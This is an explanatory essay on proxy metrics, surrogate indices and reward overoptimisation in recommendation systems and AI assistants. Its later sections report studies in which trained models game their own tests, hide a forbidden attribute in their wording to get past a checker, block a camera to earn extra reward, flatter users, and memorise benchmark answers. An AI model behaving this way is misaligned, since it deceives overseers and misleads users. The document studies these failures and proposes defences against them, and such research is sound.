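where *c* is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, and *v* compares the random noise in measuring the proxy with how much the proxy's true effect varies from test to test. A metric can be a poor proxy because it has little to do with the long-term outcome, or because it is so noisy that a test can't tell whether it has moved. Noise falls as tests get larger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

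Suppose a company can choose between clicks and return visits. True effects on clicks correlate at 0.5 with true long-term effects, and true effects on return visits correlate at 0.9. In a test on a million users, *v* is 0.5 for clicks and 15 for return visits, and it is inversely proportional to the number of users.

| Users in the test | Quality of clicks | Quality of return visits |
|---|---|---|
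| 1 million | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 10 million | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 100 million | 0.50 | 0.84 |

For the smallest test, clicks are the better guide, even though they are much less closely related to what the company wants. A small company may therefore have a sound statistical reason to use a worse metric than a large company would.

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 tests on a large recommendation system, combining three metrics with weights that changed with the size of the test. One metric gave a statistically significant result in 37% of tests but often missed or contradicted the long-term metric. Another agreed with the long-term metric much better but was significant in only 6% of tests. The combination was significant in 18% of tests and agreed with the long-term metric best.

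The best available proxy still had a quality of only 0.30 on tests that the researchers had held back. If effects and noise follow bell curves centred on zero, as the researchers assume and roughly find, the measured effect on the proxy has the same sign as the true long-term effect in about 60% of tests, compared with 50% by chance. Many of the disagreements will involve effects too small to matter, and teams usually act only on clear results. Even so, the proxy predicted the long-term effect of any single change fairly poorly.

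Zito and colleagues found the same trade-off between sensitivity and long-run accuracy across 70 metrics. The number of short-term daily users was most closely related to long-term daily users, but it was also the metric in which tests were least able to detect a change. Their combined proxy gave a significant result 8.5 times as often. They then checked it on more than 500 tests from the following six months. When the long-term metric had clearly moved, the proxy detected the change in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for short-term daily users, and it never pointed clearly in the opposite direction. In other analyses, it pointed clearly in the opposite direction in under 1% of tests.

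These are strong results for launch decisions, but "long-term" here means the last week of a 30-day test, which the proxies predict from the first week. Ranking changes can take months to have their full effect on daily users, so the outcome may still be changing in that last week. Nobody has shown that the proxies predict outcomes years later.

### What companies do in practice

The industry workshop that Sigerson and colleagues report on gives the best picture of how platforms use these methods. Its standard problem was to use a seven-day test to predict how a change in ranking would affect the number of daily users after six months. Most research on surrogates concerns ways of combining many early outcomes, but participants broadly agreed that a much simpler method is hard to beat. A company takes the short-run effect on the metric it cares about, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor,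 as its estimate of the long-run effect on that metric. They call this an *autosurrogate*.

Participants mostly judged a method by whether it would lead to the same launch decision as the long-run outcome, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. They also described cases in which autosurrogates do badly:

- The outcome may have no short version. A two-week test can't show how many people use a service at least once a month.
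- The outcome may be rare. Few people book a holiday in any given week, so a travel site needs other signs of interest.
- Early revenue may come at the expense of use, and then it is a poor guide to later revenue.
- The product may be new or radically different, in which case the company has little relevant history.

Managers lose trust in a complicated index when nobody can explain why it has risen, so participants were generally sceptical of opaque indices. They also thought it right for people to adjust an estimate when they have information that the model doesn't include, for example from interviews with users.

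Many participants doubted the assumptions behind indices learned from ordinary records of user behaviour. Pandora's long advertising experiment supports their doubts. Researchers compared the true effects with estimates from a range of methods that did not use the random assignment, and found that the estimates were often biased and some had the wrong sign. But two organisations at the workshop had built indices from such records and found that decisions based on them largely agreed with decisions based on the long-run outcome. This can happen because estimates that are too high for every change can still rank the changes correctly.

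These indices can also appear more certain than they are. Their confidence intervals are often much narrower than those for the long-run metric, especially when the early metrics explain only a small part of the later outcome. The intervals account for random error but not for the possibility that an assumption is false, as the job-training example with 1975 earnings shows.

A company needs some long experiments to validate a surrogate. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, and participants thought that even a few are very useful for checking a surrogate. Building a surrogate index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, so an index of 20 metrics needs at least 20, and in practice many more for a precise estimate. These experiments also need to test similar changes, because an index learned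 from changes to notifications may be very misleading for changes to ranking, and most companies have too few that do.

A company's long experiments may also be unrepresentative, because teams quickly stop tests that are going badly. They therefore have more evidence on how well the surrogate predicts lasting gains than on how well it predicts lasting losses, and they have to assume that it works equally well for both. The weaker evidence on losses is a serious problem for anyone worried about harm.

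Even a long experiment may not isolate the effect of one change. Engineers keep improving a new design while the test runs, and a recommendation algorithm changes as it learns from new data. After a year, the treated group has experienced a series of versions, and the result may not apply to the latest one. Despite these difficulties, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

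The participants wanted to predict long-term business outcomes, so a platform could follow all their advice without learning whether its users were better off.

### Lasting changes, hidden causes and doubtful surrogates

The original surrogate index suits treatments that end, such as a job-training course, but a new ranking algorithm keeps affecting users after the test is over. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the standard method estimates what would happen if users had the new version for two weeks and then went back to the old one. If the new version keeps making people slightly more tired of the product each week, that estimate will miss most of the effect.

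An alternative method predicts long-run outcomes in stages. It estimates how this week's activity and treatment affect next week's activity, then applies that relationship repeatedly to predict later weeks. In two long experiments on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social app, each with over a million users, this reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler ways of projecting the results forward. The method relies on each week's measures capturing everything from earlier weeks that affects later ones. It would probably fail if users were slowly losing trust but had not yet changed their behavior.

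*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) addresses hidden common causes of short-run and long-run outcomes. In a study of job training, for instance, ability may affect both early employment and later earnings, but researchers can't observe it directly. The method uses two kinds of indirect measure. One might be a test score from before the training, which reflects ability but doesn't itself affect early employment. The other might be a survey after the training of people's confidence in looking for work, which doesn't help predict later earnings once ability and early employment are known. Researchers can use the two together to estimate how much of the link between early employment and later earnings is due to ability. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased.

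The method can't account for an effect that bypasses the early outcomes. Hung and Chen have to assume that no such effect exists, because the treatment and the later outcome never appear in the same dataset. This method would also miss a pupil's growing dependence on her tutor, unless one of the early measures reflected it.

A company that can observe the later outcome for some people is in a better position than one that can't. The procedure of Liu and colleagues starts with a cautious estimate, which doesn't assume surrogacy, and compares it with estimates that use different sets of surrogates. It then selects the estimate that appears to have the smallest error from bias and noise combined. If all the surrogates are misleading, it tends to choose the cautious estimate. In large samples, the procedure's expected error is at most about the same as the cautious estimate's.

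*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* reports a similar result for another method that uses known later outcomes. In the job-training example, this method had almost no bias because it gave the useless surrogate almost no weight. Neither method can predict a ten-year outcome before anyone has reached the ten-year mark. But a company that followed a random sample of users for a year could use early metrics to make its estimates from that sample more precise, rather than relying on those metrics alone.

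### When the prediction becomes the target

All these methods rely on data from past changes, which people mostly made for reasons other than raising the surrogate. Once a team's success depends on the surrogate, the team will look for new ways to raise it. A participant in the workshop gave the example of engagement after 7 days, which may have predicted engagement after 60 days in all of a company's past tests. A team that needs a good result on day 7 can get one by sending a notification every seven days, which does nothing to make people want the product two months later.

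This doesn't happen every time. Zito and colleagues found some metrics that were related to long-term use but too narrow to include in their proxy, and their company added these directly to its machine-learning systems as signals. They report that several of these changes improved users' long-term experience. The best components of their proxy were also obviously connected to what users came for, such as whether someone watched a video from the home page and was satisfied with it. A team can't easily raise a measure like that without giving people something they like, at least at the time.

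The company also recalculates its proxy every five or six months to check that it still predicts the long-term metric. But if the long-term metric comes from the fourth week of a test, recalculating will not reveal damage that appears later. In the earlier example of an app that doubles its notifications, users open more of them every week until week 17, so each updated proxy would still make extra notifications look good for the company.

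A better safeguard, which Zito and colleagues recommend, is to exclude one group of users from every change the company launches based on the proxy. After a year, the company can compare this group with everyone else. If the proxy has been misleading, the combined effect of fifty launches will be much easier to detect than the effect of one, though the company will still have to find out which launches caused the harm.

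An AI developer could also use a surrogate index in training. The reward model would predict how a user will feel about the advice in three months, rather than which answer she will prefer now. This should be a better target than immediate approval, because it would penalise flattery that people come to regret. But training optimises a metric far more strongly than a series of A/B tests does. The model being trained might find answers that score well only because the reward model's data contained nothing like them, just as models' proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments kept rising after their gold scores had begun to fall.

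An index also can't predict an outcome that nobody has recorded. Platforms can predict retention because they have years of data on who came back, but very few know which of their users became lonelier or forgot how to write a letter without help. AI assistants came into wide use only in late 2022, so no dataset yet links someone's first weeks with one to their life ten years later. When such data exist, they will describe assistants from the early 2020s, and it will be doubtful whether the same relationships hold for the assistants in use by then.

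Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a shared library of surrogate indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, for outcomes such as earnings, mortality and education. AI developers could start a similar library for users' friendships and their skills without AI help. They could survey and test a random sample of users every year, including those who have stopped using the product, though the sample could not include people who are not yet born.

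## Changing the target and limiting its pursuit

A company that can't predict a long-run outcome well can still change what it optimizes, or keep its usual metric and optimize it less. Each of these remedies gives up some of the gain from optimization and relies on knowledge the company may not have.

### Rating advice once the outcome is known

A shopper asks an assistant which of three televisions can show 8K video. None can, but the assistant tells her that two can. She buys one and rates the conversation highly before the television arrives. Her rating depends partly on how she expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant's answer influenced that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings rewards an assistant for making people too optimistic. It proposes that raters judge a conversation only after seeing what it led to.

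Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to real harm, so the researchers simulate them:

1. A simulated user talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy something.
2. A language model works out what follows, such as whether the television meets the user's requirement.
3. The rater sees this outcome and then chooses the better of two conversations.
4. Training proceeds as usual, but on these later judgements.

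The simulated outcome of a purchase doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the product, so the assistant can't raise its rating by creating false hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate. If it is inaccurate, though, the assistant will learn to give advice that suits the simulated world rather than the real one.

The researchers trained small open models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, rated the advice and simulated the outcomes. In the shopping task, a purchase scored −1 if the product lacked what the user needed. Otherwise, its score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. When the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below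 zero. Both rose when it trained on hindsight ratings, which were given after the simulated outcomes.

The researchers then tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 people, who rated the conversation twice.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew whether the product suited them | 2.65 | 3.71 |
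| Average score of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

Hindsight training kept almost all of the immediate satisfaction, and the remaining gap of 0.05 points could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that the timing of ratings can affect what an assistant learns, and that real people benefit, although the training ratings came from a simulation.

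The shopping task suits the method unusually well. The outcome was a single fact about a requirement the shopper had already stated, and she learned it within minutes. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a shopper whom the assistant had wrongly talked out of buying a good television had no reason to lower her rating. It is much harder to simulate how a reply about a quarrel will affect a friendship over five years. Liang and colleagues accept that multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also fails when the outcome changes the person who judges it. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob would look back on his conversion to conspiracy theories and approve of it.

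### Asking users later

Anderson and colleagues instead propose a well-being mode in which real users who opt in would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation, for example about regret or progress towards their goals. The company would first use the answers to evaluate its assistant, and train on them only once researchers had validated them. Users could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

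Training on late answers raises the *credit-assignment problem* of working out which of many earlier actions caused a result. A user might have 40 conversations with an assistant in a month, with ten replies in each, and then say that she regrets ending a relationship. Her one answer is feedback on 400 replies, most of which probably had nothing to do with her regret. If training makes all 400 less likely, it will mostly discourage harmless replies.

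Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this, which take different amounts of work. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. Those scores are proxies too, so someone has to check them against later outcomes. A harder method is to train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out, and to reward each reply according to how it changes the prediction. For example, the predicted chance of regret might start at 20%, rise to 35% after a reassuring reply and fall to 15% after a searching question. The first reply scores −15 and the second +20. The scores always add up to the total improvement in the prediction, here 5 points, so raising the risk and then lowering it again earns no extra reward. However, the scores will miss anything the prediction leaves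 out.

The most demanding method is to compare whole conversations and favour those that people regret less. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer each time, and rating replies one at a time will not penalise it, but over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the truth. Comparing whole histories could reveal this without having to assign credit to each reply, but someone has to collect the outcomes over time.

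Critics object that follow-ups are noisy, expensive and intrusive. The cost depends on what the company uses them for. A company with 500 million users could survey 50,000 of them and, if one in ten replied, estimate the share of respondents who regret its model's advice to within about 1.4 percentage points. Training the model would require many more answers, because the company would need to identify which kinds of advice lead to regret.

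The same distinction matters for privacy. To compare two versions of an assistant, a company needs only each person's answer and the version she used. To train on the answers, it must also link each one to the person's conversations, which may include details about her health or marriage. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. They add that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, and nobody audits how this affects people's lives. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make follow-up data safe to hold.

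Another objection is that a company could leave training alone and add reminders or warnings to the product. Anderson and colleagues reply that these additions will keep conflicting with a model that has learned to please. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o gives this some support, since the company first changed the model's instructions but restored the old version the next day. Anderson and colleagues don't report a trial of their proposal, so nobody knows how useful an assistant would remain in a well-being mode.

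### Feeds ranked for something else

Platforms have more experience with changing what a feed promotes, and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos did not reduce its viewing time in the long run. Outside researchers can also test such changes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition organised at the University of California, Berkeley, invited teams to design alternative ranking algorithms for testing on consenting users' feeds through a browser extension.

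This design lets researchers test a ranking that the platform might never try. But an extension mainly works with posts the platform supplies, and writers will keep producing whatever the platform's own algorithm rewards. A trial with a few thousand users therefore can't show what would happen if the platform changed its algorithm for everyone. The designers also have to choose what to promote, and even ranking tweets by readers' stated preferences had drawbacks when Milli and colleagues tried it.

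### Guardrails and sets of metrics

A company can keep its target and add a *guardrail metric*, which must not fall below a set level while the target rises. In Neth's two-feature example, a floor under the omitted feature limited or prevented the harm. Most products have more than one feature that the target omits, so we can add a third feature, *z*. True utility is now *x* + *y* + *z*, the company maximizes *x*, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* + 2^*z* can't exceed 20. All three features start at 2, for a utility of 6, and none can go below zero.

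| Guardrails | *x* | *y* | *z* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 |
| *y* at least 2 | 3.91 | 2 | 0 | 5.91 |
| *y* and *z* at least 2 | 3.58 | 2 | 2 | 7.58 |

Protecting *y* alone prevents most of the damage, but utility still ends slightly below where it started because the optimizer reduces *z* as far as it can. With both guardrails, *x* rises 73% as much as it would with none, and utility comes fairly close to its maximum of 8.21. Guardrails can therefore preserve much of the gain if the company knows what to protect. As Neth points out, a set of proxies can still miss features that nobody can measure.

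Guardrails also have statistical problems. A company that blocks only launches with a statistically significant drop will let through drops too small to detect. Fifty launches that each lower a metric by 0.1% will together lower it by about 5%. The company can catch this by comparing users who received the launches with a group that received none, as Zito and colleagues recommend for proxies. Adding guardrails produces more false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, 64% of harmless changes would set off at least one, and teams would learn to ignore the alarms.

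### Staying close to known behaviour

Developers can also penalise a model for moving too far from behaviour they already know. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the situations they have in mind. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars were used to try to improve traffic made up mostly of human drivers. Higher average speed normally means shorter journeys, so speed looks like a good proxy. Cars trained to maximise it learned to block the on-ramps, which let the highway flow freely while everyone on the ramps waited. Human drivers almost never do this, so their past behaviour did not reveal that the proxy would fail.

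Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the trained system's behaviour departs from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving:

- objective = proxy reward − λ√χ²
- λ = σ√(1 − *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, both under the base policy. λ is 0.87σ when *r* is 0.5, but only 0.14σ when *r* is 0.99. The *χ² divergence* measures how much the new system's behaviour differs from the old one's. It is the ratio of the new frequency to the old for each situation and action, averaged over the new system's behaviour, minus 1.

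Current language model training usually penalises the KL divergence instead, which responds less strongly to behaviour that was rare in the old system. Suppose a new system does something 10% of the time that the old one did 1% of the time. If the old one had done it only 0.01% of the time, the KL penalty would be about four times as large, but the √χ² penalty would be about eleven times as large.

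Where the researchers measure the departure from usual behaviour also matters. In a simulation of diabetes care, a system whose proxy prioritised saving money on insulin could give slightly less than usual at each step. Every dose looked nearly normal, but over time the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on each action would stay small in this case, so Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise changes in the states the patient reaches. A product could do similar harm through many small nudges, but this penalty would catch it only if the company recorded the user's condition as well as the product's actions.

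The table gives the true reward in three of their simulations, where higher is better, using the most successful penalty in each.

| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the true goal | Share of possible gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
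| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |

The last column compares the improvement over the base policy with the improvement from training directly on the true goal. The penalty prevented disaster in all three simulations and achieved most of the possible gain in two. In the pandemic simulation, the best policy was probably very different from the base policy, so staying close to the base policy missed most of the benefit. In a test with language models, where a larger reward model stood in for the true goal, the score rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with the χ² penalty and to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty. It fell to 9.16 with no penalty.

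These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and report the one with the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true goal can't make that choice. The formula for λ doesn't solve this, because she would need some measurements of the goal to estimate *r*. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train a system to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across five environments, and steadier performance when the correlation varies. But their method also needs a value for *r* and a base policy.

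The larger problem for long-run welfare is that the base policy may already do harm. If an assistant starts out flattering people, it can continue without incurring the penalty for departing from the base policy. The penalty therefore doesn't protect users from existing failures whose effects take years to appear, though it does protect them from unfamiliar new ones.

### Several reward models

Training exploits the mistakes of any single reward model, so Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) train five on the same data from different random starting points and compare their scores. In an invented example, the five models score an ordinary good answer and another answer that the third model mistakenly scores too high.

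| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Exploit | 5, 4, 15, 5, 6 | 7 | 4 | −1.2 |

Averaging the scores still favours the exploit. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, favours the good answer.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in a setting like Gao and colleagues' experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules prevented the late fall in the gold score. Final scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules worked fully only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20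 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles can therefore improve results as well as make them safer, but they require training more reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar performance from one reward model with three output layers, which needs less training.

The method depends on the reward models making different mistakes. If raters prefer flattery, all five models will learn to score it highly, and their agreement will make those scores look reliable. An ensemble reduces errors in predicting what raters like, but it doesn't narrow the gap between what raters like and what is good for users over years.

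### Stopping early and replacing the proxy

Another way to limit the harm is to optimize a proxy only until welfare starts to fall, then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing whether welfare is rising or falling, but not a full measure of it. Stopping a little too soon may lose little of the gain from optimization, since much of it can come early.

Neth thinks this could work in public policy and for AI systems that people can switch off, but points out that harm may be delayed. If a harm takes six months to appear and a company launches two changes a week, it will have launched about 50 more before it notices the first one's effects, and some of those may also be causing harm that hasn't appeared yet. Neth also notes that welfare can fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy. A comparison group kept on the old version can help show whether a change caused the fall, but it doesn't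 make a slow harm appear sooner.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy continually. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true utility that an extra unit of resources would add if spent on that feature. The proxy at any moment includes only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimizer holds the others fixed. In Neth's two-feature example, an extra unit of resources at (4, 2) adds about 0.09 to *x* or 0.36 to *y*, so resources should move from *x* to *y* until an extra unit would add the same amount to either, which happens at the best point, (3.32, 3.32). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process reaches the best feasible state if Compactness holds.

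Neth objects that the company would need to measure every feature and how true utility responds to each, but it uses a proxy because it can't measure all of this. It would also have to hold the remaining features constant without being able to observe them.

This objection rules out the procedure as a general solution. But proxies are often necessary only because measuring the goal every day would be too expensive, and such goals can still be measured occasionally. A tutoring company can't give every pupil a supervised exam after every lesson, but it can examine 1,000 pupils once a year and revise its weekly metric if the metric and the exam results have diverged. Occasional measurement can guide a series of imperfect proxies in this way, and Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure. Occasional measurement helps much less with effects that take a generation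 to appear, because pursuing the proxy may cause harm before the first measurement is possible.

### A short-sighted learner with a far-sighted judge

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a way to train AI agents called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is similar to a chess teacher praising a move because it prepares an attack ten moves later. A pupil who plays only for praise on her next move may then play far-sighted chess without looking ahead herself.

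Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action according to its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement:

- ordinary training maximizes *r*(now) + expected later rewards
- MONA maximizes *r*(now) + the overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another model, must estimate how much an action improves future prospects without looking at what the action actually leads to. A system can therefore optimize over a short horizon even when the overseer evaluates its actions over a long one. Training on thumbs-up ratings of single replies uses a short horizon for both optimization and evaluation.

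This removes the incentive to take a step only to set up a later reward. A system trained with MONA wouldn't show Bob his first conspiracy video to get better ratings from him later, unless the overseer thought converting him was a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

In a programming task, a language model wrote tests for a problem, then code that had to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

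A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. With MONA, its score was close to the best achievable without using nationality.

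In a grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both into the hole to collect extra reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well.

These settings are small, and the researchers built each one to contain a trick that needs several steps. In the first setting, they also told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. The experiments are good evidence that shortening the optimizer's horizon can prevent such tricks, but not good evidence of how often the tricks would arise in a commercial assistant.

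In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer's approval depended on what happened when a fixed copy of a model completed the task. The hidden messages returned, because the agent could influence the copy's decision. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn against hindsight feedback such as Liang and colleagues', and suggest that overseers judge whether a plan looks good in advance. But MONA and hindsight feedback address different faults. MONA can't prevent flattery, because flattery wins approval in a single step, whereas hindsight may reveal that it led to a bad decision. The shopping experiment supports using hindsight feedback for an assistant that gives one-off advice, but the loan experiment is a reason to be cautious about using it for an agent that takes hundreds of actions and can affect how others judge it.

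MONA's main drawback is that agents won't learn good plans that their overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback outweighed the benefits for the systems of the time, whose potential for harm was limited, but they recommended MONA for much more capable systems.

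The method also depends on an overseer who can tell what will help. An experienced teacher may know that pupils who receive complete solutions forget them by the summer, so training on her approval could produce a better tutor. Nobody yet has comparable experience of how talking to a chatbot every day affects people over 20 years.

### Approval with a floor on regret

A company that trains its assistant on thumbs-up ratings could combine several of these remedies. It could ask a random sample of users, thirty days after giving them advice, whether they regret what they did as a result. It could then launch the version with the highest approval, provided that at least 95% of the answers report no regret. The figures below are invented.

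| Version | Approval | No regret after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 70% | 97% |
| Warm | 76% | 96% |
| Flattering | 84% | 91% |

The floor leads the company to launch the warm version instead of the flattering one. The warm version's approval is 6 points higher than the candid version's, while the flattering version's is 14 points higher. The company can also apply the floor in training by rewarding approval plus λ times the predicted chance of no regret, and raising λ until the floor is met. In this example, any λ between 1.6 and 6 gives the warm version the highest score.

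The floor should catch harms that people notice within a month and blame on the advice. These include a purchase that turns out to be useless, a resignation letter sent in anger, and the messages to partners that some Claude users later said weren't really theirs. It would miss several others:

- **Slow harms.** A student who lets the assistant write her essays may not find out that she can't write until an exam in the spring.
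- **Harms that change the user's judgement.** Someone whom the assistant has convinced that his sister is plotting against him won't regret cutting her off.
- **Missed opportunities.** An assistant that always advises people to do nothing will give them few actions to regret. Training could push it towards excessive caution.
- **Harms to a small group.** Suppose a new version of the candid assistant harms 2% of users so badly that all of them regret its advice. The share without regret falls from 97% to 95.1%, and the version passes.
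- **Harms to people who don't answer.** If 20% of satisfied users reply to the survey but only 10% of regretful ones do, the flattering version will appear to have 95.3% without regret, and it will pass too.

The company can reduce the last two problems by setting a separate floor for vulnerable users, where it can identify them, and by following up with people who don't reply. It can delay a launch to give slower harms time to appear, but it will then correct its mistakes more slowly. The survey could also become a target. An assistant trained over many conversations might learn to remind people, shortly before day 30, how well everything had turned out. Training it one reply at a time, as in MONA, would remove the incentive to plan this in advance, but a single reply that made people feel better about a bad decision could still win approval.

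The company also surveys only the person who received the advice. If she sends her brother a cruel message and feels better for it, the company will record a success.

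## What AI developers measure themselves by

A company that limited how much users could regret using its assistant would sometimes have to reject the version they liked best. Whether its managers would do so depends partly on how their employers, customers and investors judge them.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Around 1990, Americans debated whether to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) showed that the critics could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly. When a job has several parts, paying for results affects which parts people attend to as well as how hard they work.

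Suppose an AI developer employs an engineer to make its model more capable and to look for ways the model could do harm. The company can measure her capability work with benchmarks but has no measure of her safety work. She is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and to split the time as her manager asks. Suppose also that *c* hours on capability and *s* hours on safety are worth 10√*c* + 10√*s* to the company, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before.

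| | Hours on capability | Hours on safety | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 89 |
| Bonus for benchmark scores | 50 | 0 | 71 |

The bonus makes her work ten hours longer, but she spends all her time on capability, because an hour on safety tires her just as much and earns her nothing. The company ends up with less than before, even ignoring the cost of the bonus. She would have to work 80 hours a week for the company to break even.

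Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result of this kind for jobs in which the unmeasured task is vital, meaning that the rest of the work is worthless without it. Fixed pay is then best, however easy the other task is to measure. In less extreme cases, a bonus draws away only some of the worker's effort, and a weak bonus may be better than either a strong one or none. If the scores are accurate, their formula for the best bonus comes down to this:

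- best bonus per hour = value of an hour on the measured task − (value of an hour on the unmeasured task × hours of it lost for each hour gained)

Suppose an extra hour of work is worth $100 on capability and $150 on safety, and each hour added to capability takes half an hour away from safety. The best bonus for capability work is then $100 − $75 = $25 an hour. If each added hour took 40 minutes away from safety, the best bonus would be zero. Noisy scores also lower the best bonus when the worker dislikes risk.

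These results hold only if people do some of the unmeasured work without a reward for it. An engineer with no interest in safety won't take it up just because the company has cut her bonus. The unmeasured work must also be valuable enough for the results to hold. If safety work in the first example were worth only 3√*s*, the best split of a 40-hour week would be worth 66, and the bonus might be worth its cost.

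Safety is hard to score partly because the worst failures are rare. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Capability is much easier to score, for example with a set of programming problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that a company concerned with both safety and capability should limit its rewards for capability. But their reasoning assumes an employer who values both tasks and sets the pay. Customers and investors reward the AI company itself, and none of them alone can decide to reward capability less.

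Another of their remedies is to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another, with steadier pay. A separate safety team fits this description, but it protects users only if it can affect what the company launches. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relays a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the flattering model of spring 2025, and the company overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

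### What a benchmark score is worth

Strong rewards for capability would do less harm if the scores measured capability well. For a time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability in announcements of new models. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. The model gets a description of each problem and the existing code, and its solution has to pass tests it isn't shown.

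In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers had audited 138 problems that one of its earlier models often failed. They judged that 59.4% had serious flaws, although three experts had checked every problem when OpenAI put the benchmark together. Many of the tests rejected correct answers. One problem's tests required a function name that its description never mentioned.

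The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The audit focused on the problems most likely to be flawed, so the rest of the benchmark is probably sounder, but the audited problems are also the ones on which leading models differ.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the 500-problem test, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and has an interest in how people interpret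 it, but here it published evidence against its own model.

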